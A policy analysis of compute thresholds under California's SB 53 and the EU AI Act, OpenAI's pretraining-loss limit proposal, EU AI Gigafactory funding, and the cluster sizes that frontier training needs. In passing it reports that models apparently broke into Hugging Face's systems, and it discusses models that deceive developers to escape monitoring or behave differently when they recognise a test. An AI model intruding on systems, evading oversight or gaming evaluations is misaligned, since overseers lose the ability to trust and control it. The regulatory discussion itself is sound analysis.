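Under SB 53, compute determines which companies are covered as well as which models. According to the definitions published by the California Department of Technology, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is also a "large frontier developer". The count includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

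Unlike the EU, California also has a timetable for reviewing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply before training, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the developer may have the only precise figure.

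The choice also matters beyond California. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026). Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

### California's review and the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This statement contributed to unconfirmed reports that a state review blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 operations, but "reporting threshold" could refer to either of two conditions.

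If the research model that played the broadest role took less than 10^26 operations to train, it was not a "frontier model" under SB 53. A break-in that injured nobody could also fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, however large the model was. Under that definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

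The law's history gives some support to the second explanation. Pho reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill. That bill also had a threshold of 10^26 operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it would not have covered smaller models either. But its definition of a safety incident was wider and included some cases of a model acting on its own without causing injury.

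California's government published a broader review of its AI safety rules on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends widening incident reporting and letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopts these proposals, the 10^26 threshold will matter less. Lowering the compute threshold alone would leave the narrow definition of an incident in place.

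### Three test cases

Three invented models show how the options for the EU differ:

- an older model, released in December 2024 and trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a leading model, released in late 2026 and trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26;
- a small model, also released in late 2026, which its developer distilled from a much larger one and trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the Act's relative definition, the stricter class should include the leading model but not the older one. It should include the distilled model only if that model's capabilities come close to the frontier. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability might want to include all three.

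| Option | Older model | Leading model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Raise to 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lower to 10^24 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A tenth of the largest run | Caught at release, missed now | Narrowly missed | Missed |
| 10^25, adjusted for better methods since 2024 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Test scores close to the best | Missed | Caught | Depends on its scores |
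| All models of large developers | Caught if the developer is large | Caught if the developer is large | Caught if the developer is large |

### Raising, keeping or lowering the number

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring the EU into line with California. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models would be above the threshold at the end of 2026 instead of 77. But the change would also exclude the leading model in the example and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

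The Commission could still designate a model that the threshold wrongly missed, but it would have to find the model itself, whereas the provider of a wrongly covered model can contest the presumption. This is a reason to keep the threshold somewhat too low, provided that the AI Office can deal quickly with models that don't belong in the class.

The present procedure is not especially quick or clear for the older model. Its provider would have found it hard to contest the presumption in 2024, when the model was close to the frontier. The model is now much weaker than the best ones, but the Act provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. If providers could request a new assessment once a model had fallen well behind the frontier, there would be fewer unnecessary cases, and new leading models would still be covered.

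Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the distilled model and many others. A training run of that size costs about $700,000, which small companies and some research groups can afford. They would have to notify the Commission and contest the presumption even if their models were far from the frontier. A developer could also distil a still smaller model and stay below the new threshold.

An intermediate number such as 6 × 10^25 would separate the older model from the leading one, but two more years of compute growth and better methods could make it as outdated as 10^25 is now. Raising the number would also loosen the rules for companies that modify other people's models. A threshold of 10^26 would raise the Commission's fallback, which applies when the original model's compute is unknown, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

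### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A relative threshold would rise automatically and keep the number of new models it covers each year fairly stable. If it were set at a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, the leading model in the example would fall just below it. Setting it at about 3% would lower it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cover the leading model, and also the older one if the threshold applied to models already on the market.

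The law would therefore have to specify when the threshold applies. In December 2024 the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the older model matched the record when it came out. If the threshold applied only at release, that model would stay in the stricter class permanently. If the threshold also moved for existing models, the model would leave that class after a couple of years, but a provider's duties would then depend on its competitors' training runs.

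Estimates of the largest run are also uncertain. If Astra's true compute is three times the outside estimate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 2.8 × 10^26. Providers couldn't plan around such a threshold unless the Commission published an official figure, for example once a year, based on the compute figures that companies report to it. Even then, one company could raise the threshold for everyone by training a single very large model, whether or not the model was any good. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was a very large run that didn't produce a leading model.

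It is unclear whether Article 51(3) would let the Commission replace the number with a formula. Updating the number every year by delegated act would be legally safer and have much the same effect.

### Effective compute

Another option is to count effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods since a reference date. A new model would then get a higher figure than an old one trained with the same number of operations.

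The table takes August 2024, when the Act entered into force, as the reference date. It uses three of the published estimates of how fast methods improve.

| Improvement per year | Older model | Leading model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 |

Every figure is above 10^25, so a fixed threshold for effective compute would cover all three models. It would have the same effect as lowering the ordinary threshold each year. If methods improve threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP with 2024 methods corresponds to about 8 × 10^23 today. If they improve sixfold, it corresponds to 1.5 × 10^23, close to the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. A fixed threshold for effective compute suits a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger, but under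 the Act's relative definition, the threshold would have to rise as the best models improve.

The adjustment ranks the leading model clearly above the older one, but its size depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Depending on that rate, the leading model's figure varies by a factor of 15, and the distilled model ranks either below the older model or well above it. The adjustment also applies the same average rate to every developer, so it can't be used to identify a company with unusually good methods. It would be unreasonable to expect a provider to calculate such a number to within 30%.

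Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind argue that updating the threshold from time to time is unlikely to be enough now that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training also drive capability, though it could work if better pretraining methods were the only change. They therefore recommend research into better measures of compute.

### Capability tests

Tests measure capability, which is what the Act is concerned with, and the Commission already has the power to adopt them. They would also distinguish best between the three cases. The leading model would exceed any sensible threshold. The older model would fall below a threshold set near current scores, because recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index amounts to about 26 points over two years. The distilled model would be in the stricter class only if it scored above the threshold.

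A fixed test score becomes outdated just as a fixed amount of compute does, so the Commission would have to keep raising it or define it as a distance from the best model's score. Measurement error limits how narrow that distance can be. An error of ten points, common for a single score, equals most of a year's progress, so many models near the threshold could be placed on the wrong side of it.

Tests also come later than compute estimates, and companies can game them more easily. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as pretraining improves, which would make test results harder to trust.

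These problems are manageable if capability tests supplement the compute threshold. The Commission could keep 10^25 FLOP as an early trigger for notification, use tests to exempt models that are clearly behind the frontier, and require providers of smaller models to report when a model reaches a certain score. This reporting requirement would close the largest gap in the present rules. Article 51(3) provides for the benchmarks, though a duty to report scores might need a clearer legal basis in the Act.

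### Regulating developers by size or spending

The EU could apply the stricter duties to any company whose revenue or spending on AI development exceeds a certain amount, instead of classifying each model. Epoch AI and its coauthors mention company-level regulation as a way to avoid disputes about which kinds of compute to count. Companies know their size before they train anything, and auditors already check their accounts. A company-level rule could also cover models kept for internal use.

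Such a rule would cover the three test models only if large companies had developed them. It would not cover a start-up that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. If the rule measured size by revenue, it would also not cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much. Spending on research and computing would be a better measure for such laboratories, but companies report it less consistently. A rule based on size alone would also place heavy duties on a large company for its minor models.

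SB 53 combines company size with compute, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has done a training run at or above the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has reportedly proposed that rules cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. That would cover the older model and the leading model and exempt small companies, but it would miss the distilled model. In California, it would cover many models that the current threshold excludes, including most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. In the EU, where the threshold is already 10^25 FLOP, it would narrow the rules by exempting smaller providers.

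### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss on text not used in training. He expresses this loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token. With the usual natural logarithm, a value of 0.69 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one half.

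The "common limits" Pachocki wants to base on it would be a voluntary industry standard. Before crossing a limit, developers would have to reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know what they will be (passage reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

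That range is narrow. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the same fall would have taken eleven months. Any limit in this range would have to be agreed well in advance.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better pretraining methods. Two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different losses, and the one with the lower loss usually has the stronger base. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

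Kaplan, however, has three objections to basing limits on loss, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. The first is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. A limit based on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

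Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. They could avoid a limit by changing the training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious but might struggle with subtler changes to the training data or objective.

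The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining could make development riskier. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure ignores advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Comparison is hard partly because different companies' models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models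 use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a set fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried that, while a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in larger models. Those methods could be stolen or leaked, and a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and could lead to broader limits. However, they prefer other ways of slowing development and would add restrictions on improving training methods.

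Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These fit the purpose of the AI Act better than loss alone, because the Act covers risks from finished models. Loss would be a poor replacement for the 10^25 threshold. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, although a change in how the models divide text may have distorted the comparison. If he is right, any loss threshold low enough to exclude GPT-4 would have come close to excluding GPT-5.2.

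## What public AI computing is Europe building?

The EU's 19 AI Factories give companies and researchers access to shared supercomputers, the most powerful of which has about as much AI capacity as 24,000 H100 chips. Up to seven AI Gigafactories are due to follow, each equivalent to at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100s when complete. As of early December 2026, EuroHPC had not chosen anyone to build them, and most of the EU's share of the funding depended on its next long-term budget.

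### AI Factories and today's largest machine

An AI Factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer with data, storage and technical support. Startups, established companies and researchers can use one, according to EUbusiness' *Boost for Europe's AI developers with AI Factories call for proposals*. Startups and other small and medium-sized companies get free customised support. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 13 "antennas", partner centres mostly in countries without their own factory. EUbusiness reported that the first seven factories, which EuroHPC selected in December 2024, represented a €1.5 billion investment, half of it from the EU.

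JUPITER, in Germany, is the most powerful machine in the network. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the Gigafactories estimate its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents and use it as the benchmark for the strongest existing AI Factory. At 40% utilisation, the whole of JUPITER could perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days. However, no single AI developer can count on having the whole machine, because it also serves scientific research.

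JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking covers scientific supercomputers and leaves out most commercial AI data centres. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has more than 60 times JUPITER's AI capacity. EuroHPC expects its next machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, in 2027.

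### How the Gigafactory plan changed

In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for several AI Gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's draft slides from May 2025, *AI Gigafactories*, describe up to five sites, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. Public grants could have covered up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment.

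EuroHPC had already opened an informal call for expressions of interest in AI gigafactories in April 2025, with a deadline of 20 June. The European Commission counts 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* gives the number as 76 and reports that only four or five facilities were planned at the time.

EuroHPC also needed a wider legal mandate, which the Council granted on 16 January 2026 by amending the EuroHPC regulation through Regulation 2026/150. The amendment lets a Gigafactory span several countries and limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of the Gigafactory's computing equipment. The host country must contribute at least as much as the EU. EuroHPC had planned to open the formal call in February 2026 at the earliest, but did not open it until 30 July.

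By then the plan had changed from five equal sites to seven sites of two sizes, which open small and expand later. The table lists the terms in the tender specifications.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
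| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

A medium Gigafactory can therefore open with about as much capacity as JUPITER has now. The minimum sizes of the seven sites total 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening and 600,000 after expansion, which is 40% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

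A large Gigafactory needs at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site, but the other 25,000 can be elsewhere, even in another member state. If the chips were split this way, a company that wanted to use all 100,000 for one training run would have to coordinate them over a long-distance network.

Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they receive no EU money above the ceilings in the table and can earn only a few extra points in the evaluation. A large site planned for 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 would gain 20 of the 100 points for scale and service. That category counts for a quarter of the final score, so the larger plan would add 5 points out of 100 overall.

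### What 100,000 chips means in the call

The number 100,000 hasn't changed since 2025, but it probably represents much less computing power now. The 2025 slides refer to "advanced AI processors", whereas the call uses H100-equivalents, and the H100 is no longer an advanced chip. EuroHPC scores each newer chip relative to the H100, based on the manufacturer's specifications. The last column shows how many chips of each type a large site would need.

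| Nvidia chip | Score in the call | Chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| GB200 | 3.44 | 29,000 |
| GB300 | 4.55 | 22,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 7.26 | 14,000 |

EuroHPC expects consortia to install the latest chips, so a site that meets the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents may contain only about 14,000 chips. If the 100,000 chips in the 2025 slides were chips like the GB200, a Gigafactory would have had 344,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the new minimum. The slides don't name a chip, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Some coverage missed the change. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

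EuroHPC's scores also differ from the usual comparison of peak speeds. In 16-bit format, a Grace Blackwell chip such as the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but EuroHPC scores it at 3.44 H100-equivalents. A site that reached 100,000 H100-equivalents with GB200s would have the 16-bit speed of about 73,000 H100s.

### What the sites are for, and where their size comes from

Official descriptions of the Gigafactories are ambitious. The 2025 slides say the sites will develop, train and deploy the most complex next-generation models, such as those with "tens of trillions of parameters". The European Commission writes that Europe lacks the large-scale infrastructure to train and run "the next wave of frontier AI models". In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promises "large-scale frontier AI training", along with fine-tuning and inference.

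According to the tender specifications, the sites are also meant to provide secure computing for public authorities and industry and to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Commission hopes that steady demand from the Gigafactories will help European chip designers.

None of these documents appears to derive the number of chips from an amount of training compute. The tender specifications base it on Europe's existing machines, requiring a Gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. Three to four times JUPITER's 24,000 processors is 72,000 to 96,000, which is close to the minimums of 75,000 and 100,000.

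The reference to tens of trillions of parameters is not a compute target either, because training compute also depends on the amount of data and on how many parameters are active. The 2022 study of compute-optimal training recommended roughly 25 tokens per parameter for a large model. At that ratio, training a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would take 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 16 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 12 years to do it. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size could need far less compute. The slides don't give the model's design or the amount of data, so readers can't use them to check the chip count.

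### Who pays

EuroHPC estimates that each Gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. That estimate is plausible for the larger size. The Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $5 billion.

A consortium of companies and investors finances the site in advance. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time from it and pay in instalments over five years, starting only when the site opens. Before the call, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* also listed upfront public money for equipment as an option for consortia, but the final tender provides only for purchases of computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). This protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, but the consortium has to raise all the construction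 money itself, with the public contract as security.

The costs divide as follows:

- The EU buys computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networking and software.
- Participating states, usually the host country, at least match the EU's contribution.
- The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the building and all running costs, including electricity.

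If the EU and member states contribute equally, the public share can reach 34% of equipment costs, close to the 35% in the 2025 slides. Across all seven sites, EuroHPC expects up to €5 billion from the EU, at least as much from member states and more than €20 billion from private investors. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion and the public contribution to the expansion depend on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

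The 17% limit may keep the EU's payments below the ceilings in the call. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need equipment worth about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's estimate for an entire Gigafactory. If the site's equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could contribute at most €680 million.

### How much computing time the public gets

The call guarantees the public side a share of the computing time but does not fix the percentage. The amount depends on the price per hour in the winning bid. The 2025 slides proposed a share proportional to the public investment in equipment.

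At a large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents in its first phase, a combined €400 million from the EU and the host country over five years would buy 160 million H100-equivalent hours at €2.50 an hour, or about 9% of the site's capacity. At €1 an hour, it would buy 23%. The percentage can be well below the public share of equipment costs because the hourly price also covers electricity, staff, the building and the operator's profit.

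At large sites, 60% of this time initially goes to development platforms and direct access to the hardware, and 40% to ready-made services, such as hosted models that public administrations and small companies can use without AI expertise. At medium sites, the split is 50–50. In the example with a price of €2.50, the public side would have the equivalent of about 2,200 H100s running continuously for development, including training.

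Public users could get more chips for a shorter time. The 160 million hours in the example would cover the whole site for 167 days. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large foundation model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide a single undivided block of capacity, and it has to fit the work around the commercial customers who use most of the site.

Those customers do not have to be European. The tender specifications allow large global cloud companies to buy capacity and resell it under their own control, although the site operator must screen the end users. Open Future sees a tension between this and the project's aim of reducing Europe's dependence on such companies. The coordinating company, however, must be under EU control, the site must be in a member state, and its operational data must stay in the EU.

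The hardware will probably be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. European chips are optional under the call, but bidders are expected to plan for a European software system within four years of opening.

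### Bidders and deadlines

The 18 member states that signed the joint purchasing agreement include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, according to Agence Europe. A Gigafactory needs a financial commitment from its host country, so bidders effectively have to choose a site in one of these states.

Several groups have announced plans to bid:

- Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported. They have not yet chosen the Swedish location.
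- The Spanish and Catalan governments are preparing a bid for a large site with Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.
- Portugal plans a bid for Sines, on its Atlantic coast, with up to €200 million of national money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is what a large site requires from the host country in the first phase.

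France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. This would be enough for the first phase of a medium site, but a large one would need another €100 million from France or a partner country.

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids. In October it moved the date to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The original deadline was still three weeks away, so the lack of bids was only weak evidence of low interest. On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures, according to the page for its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

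At the end of November the deadline for large sites was extended again, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with construction beginning that year.

After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to open its site. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in spring 2027, those sites must open by autumn 2028. The expansion may take another 12 months after the new EU money becomes available, and that money cannot become available before 2028. The Gigafactories are therefore unlikely to reach their full minimum size before 2029.

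## How large a cluster does it take to train a frontier model?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 146,000 chips for the same period. A developer with sole use of a 100,000-chip site could match GPT-6 Astra, the largest run known in late 2026, in about nine months. The companies that train such models have far more chips than that, partly because they use several times as much compute for experiments as for the final runs.

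### From operations to chips

The hardware formula for estimating training compute also works in reverse:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or roughly 10^15. At 40% utilisation it achieves 3.96 × 10^14. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip performs 3.42 × 10^21 operations in that time. For a target of 10^26 FLOP:

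10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

Rounding the peak speed up to exactly 10^15 lowers the result by about 1%. The 40% is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, and 100 days is about as long as GPT-4's run. The last two columns of the table give the time each run would take with a fixed number of chips.

| Target (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Days with 25,000 H100s | Days with 100,000 H100s |
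|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, the EU threshold | 2,900 | 12 | 3 |
| 10^26, California's threshold | 29,000 | 117 | 29 |
| 5 × 10^26, about Grok 4's size | 146,000 | 585 | 146 |
| 9.4 × 10^26, about Astra's size | 275,000 | 1,100 | 275 |

A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about 8.6 months. In that time, 25,000 H100s can perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 can perform about 8.9 × 10^26.

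The H100's peak speed is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, but the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero, and that the speed is half as high without it. Frontier training runs generally don't use sparsity. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief on the Gigafactories, gives the H100's speed as up to 4 quadrillion FLOP/s, which is the 8-bit figure with sparsity. Using that number in the formula would give 37,000 chips for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 146,000.

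### Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic

Few developers would build a new cluster from H100s today, so the table shows how many chips a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs under other assumptions. The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, uses an early specification of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s per 72-chip rack, as reported by Lockwood.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Chips needed |
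|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 40% | 146,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 20% | 293,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 40% | 73,000 |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40% | 58,000 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5.0 × 10^15 | 40% | 29,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.7 × 10^16 | 40% | 8,700 |

The same training run needs between 8,700 and 293,000 chips depending on the chip and the number format, so a chip count means little unless the planner also specifies both.

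Epoch AI states in the *Methodology* for its data centre database that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If so, the 16-bit figures overstate the size of the cluster a leading company needs. The cluster halves in size only if all the arithmetic runs in 8 bits at the same utilisation. If half of the operations stay in 16 bits, the H100 cluster shrinks from 146,000 chips to 110,000.

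The choice of number format also matters for the Gigafactories, because EuroHPC's scoring counts newer chips as more H100-equivalents than their 16-bit speed would. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 chips would need about 200 days for a 16-bit training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 146 days for 100,000 actual H100s. The GB200 site would need about 100 days if the run used 8-bit format.

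### Lower utilisation

Utilisation of 40% is a good result for a well-tuned pretraining run, and less experienced teams may not reach it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for two Chinese companies. Both companies use H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume an efficiency of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so specialists don't have a settled figure.

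A moderate amount of reinforcement learning can therefore require a much larger cluster. Suppose it accounts for a fifth of a run's operations and achieves 10% utilisation, while pretraining achieves 40%. The chip time needed is proportional to 0.8 ÷ 0.4 + 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 4, compared with 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 without reinforcement learning. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then need 234,000 H100s instead of 146,000. If reinforcement learning made up half of the operations, it would need 366,000.

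Grok 4 shows how much estimates of cluster size can vary. Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours for that run corresponds to about 102,000 chips running for 100 days. The figure implies that the chips achieved 57% of their 16-bit peak speed. At 40%, the same number of operations would have taken 146,000 chips over the same 100 days.

### Access to only part of a site

The calculations so far are for a developer that uses the whole site. If the developer can use only a quarter of a 100,000-chip site, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 117 days instead of 29. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 585 days, more than twice as long as the longest worthwhile run.

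Public users of a Gigafactory could get much less than a quarter of its capacity. In the earlier example of a large site's first phase, their share for development work was equivalent to about 2,200 H100s running continuously for five years. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, those chips would take 133 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than three and a half years to reach 10^26.

If the operator let public users use all their development time on a single run, the five-year allowance would amount to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to train one model above California's threshold, but it would leave no time for other development work.

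According to Sieker, pretraining usually requires a very large, well-connected cluster at one site, while developers can spread reinforcement learning and inference across several sites. A large Gigafactory may keep 25,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere. If pretraining could use only the 75,000 at the main site, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 195 days.

### The largest private sites

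According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI site in September 2024 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is now Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. The table shows how long each of four private sites would take to train a frontier model if it did nothing else. The figures for Sines and Hyperion are projections.

| Site | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Days for Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
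|---|---|---|---|
| Start Campus, Sines, Portugal, September 2027 | 470,000 | 31 | 59 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, March 2026 | 690,000 | 21 | 40 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 10 | 18 |
| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million | 4 | 7 |

Portugal also wants to host a Gigafactory in Sines, where the cloud company Nscale was running about 32,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft in April 2026. If the site expands as planned, Microsoft alone will have almost five times the minimum size of a large Gigafactory, and more than a year earlier. Sieker also lists a site near Paris with a planned 500,000 H100-equivalents for Mistral, but cautions that many such projects have only been announced.

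These comparisons overstate what a company would use for one model, because a data centre may serve several customers or run several jobs. Colossus 2 has at least three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Astra's chips were equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about that much capacity at the start of 2026 and twice as much by late May, so the run may have used all of the site's capacity at the start of the year or half of its capacity in late May.

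A cluster can also be larger than a single site if a company links several campuses. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon, and companies have so far demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

### What the 2028 run would need

Gigafactories that open in 2028 will have to handle that year's training runs, so the planner needs to project the target forward. The table starts with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to finish each run in 100 days, again assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. The last column is for a developer that stays near 10^26 FLOP, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

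| Year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Constant 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 146,000 | 146,000 | 29,000 |
| 2026 | 730,000 | 370,000 | 29,000 |
| 2027 | 3.7 million | 910,000 | 29,000 |
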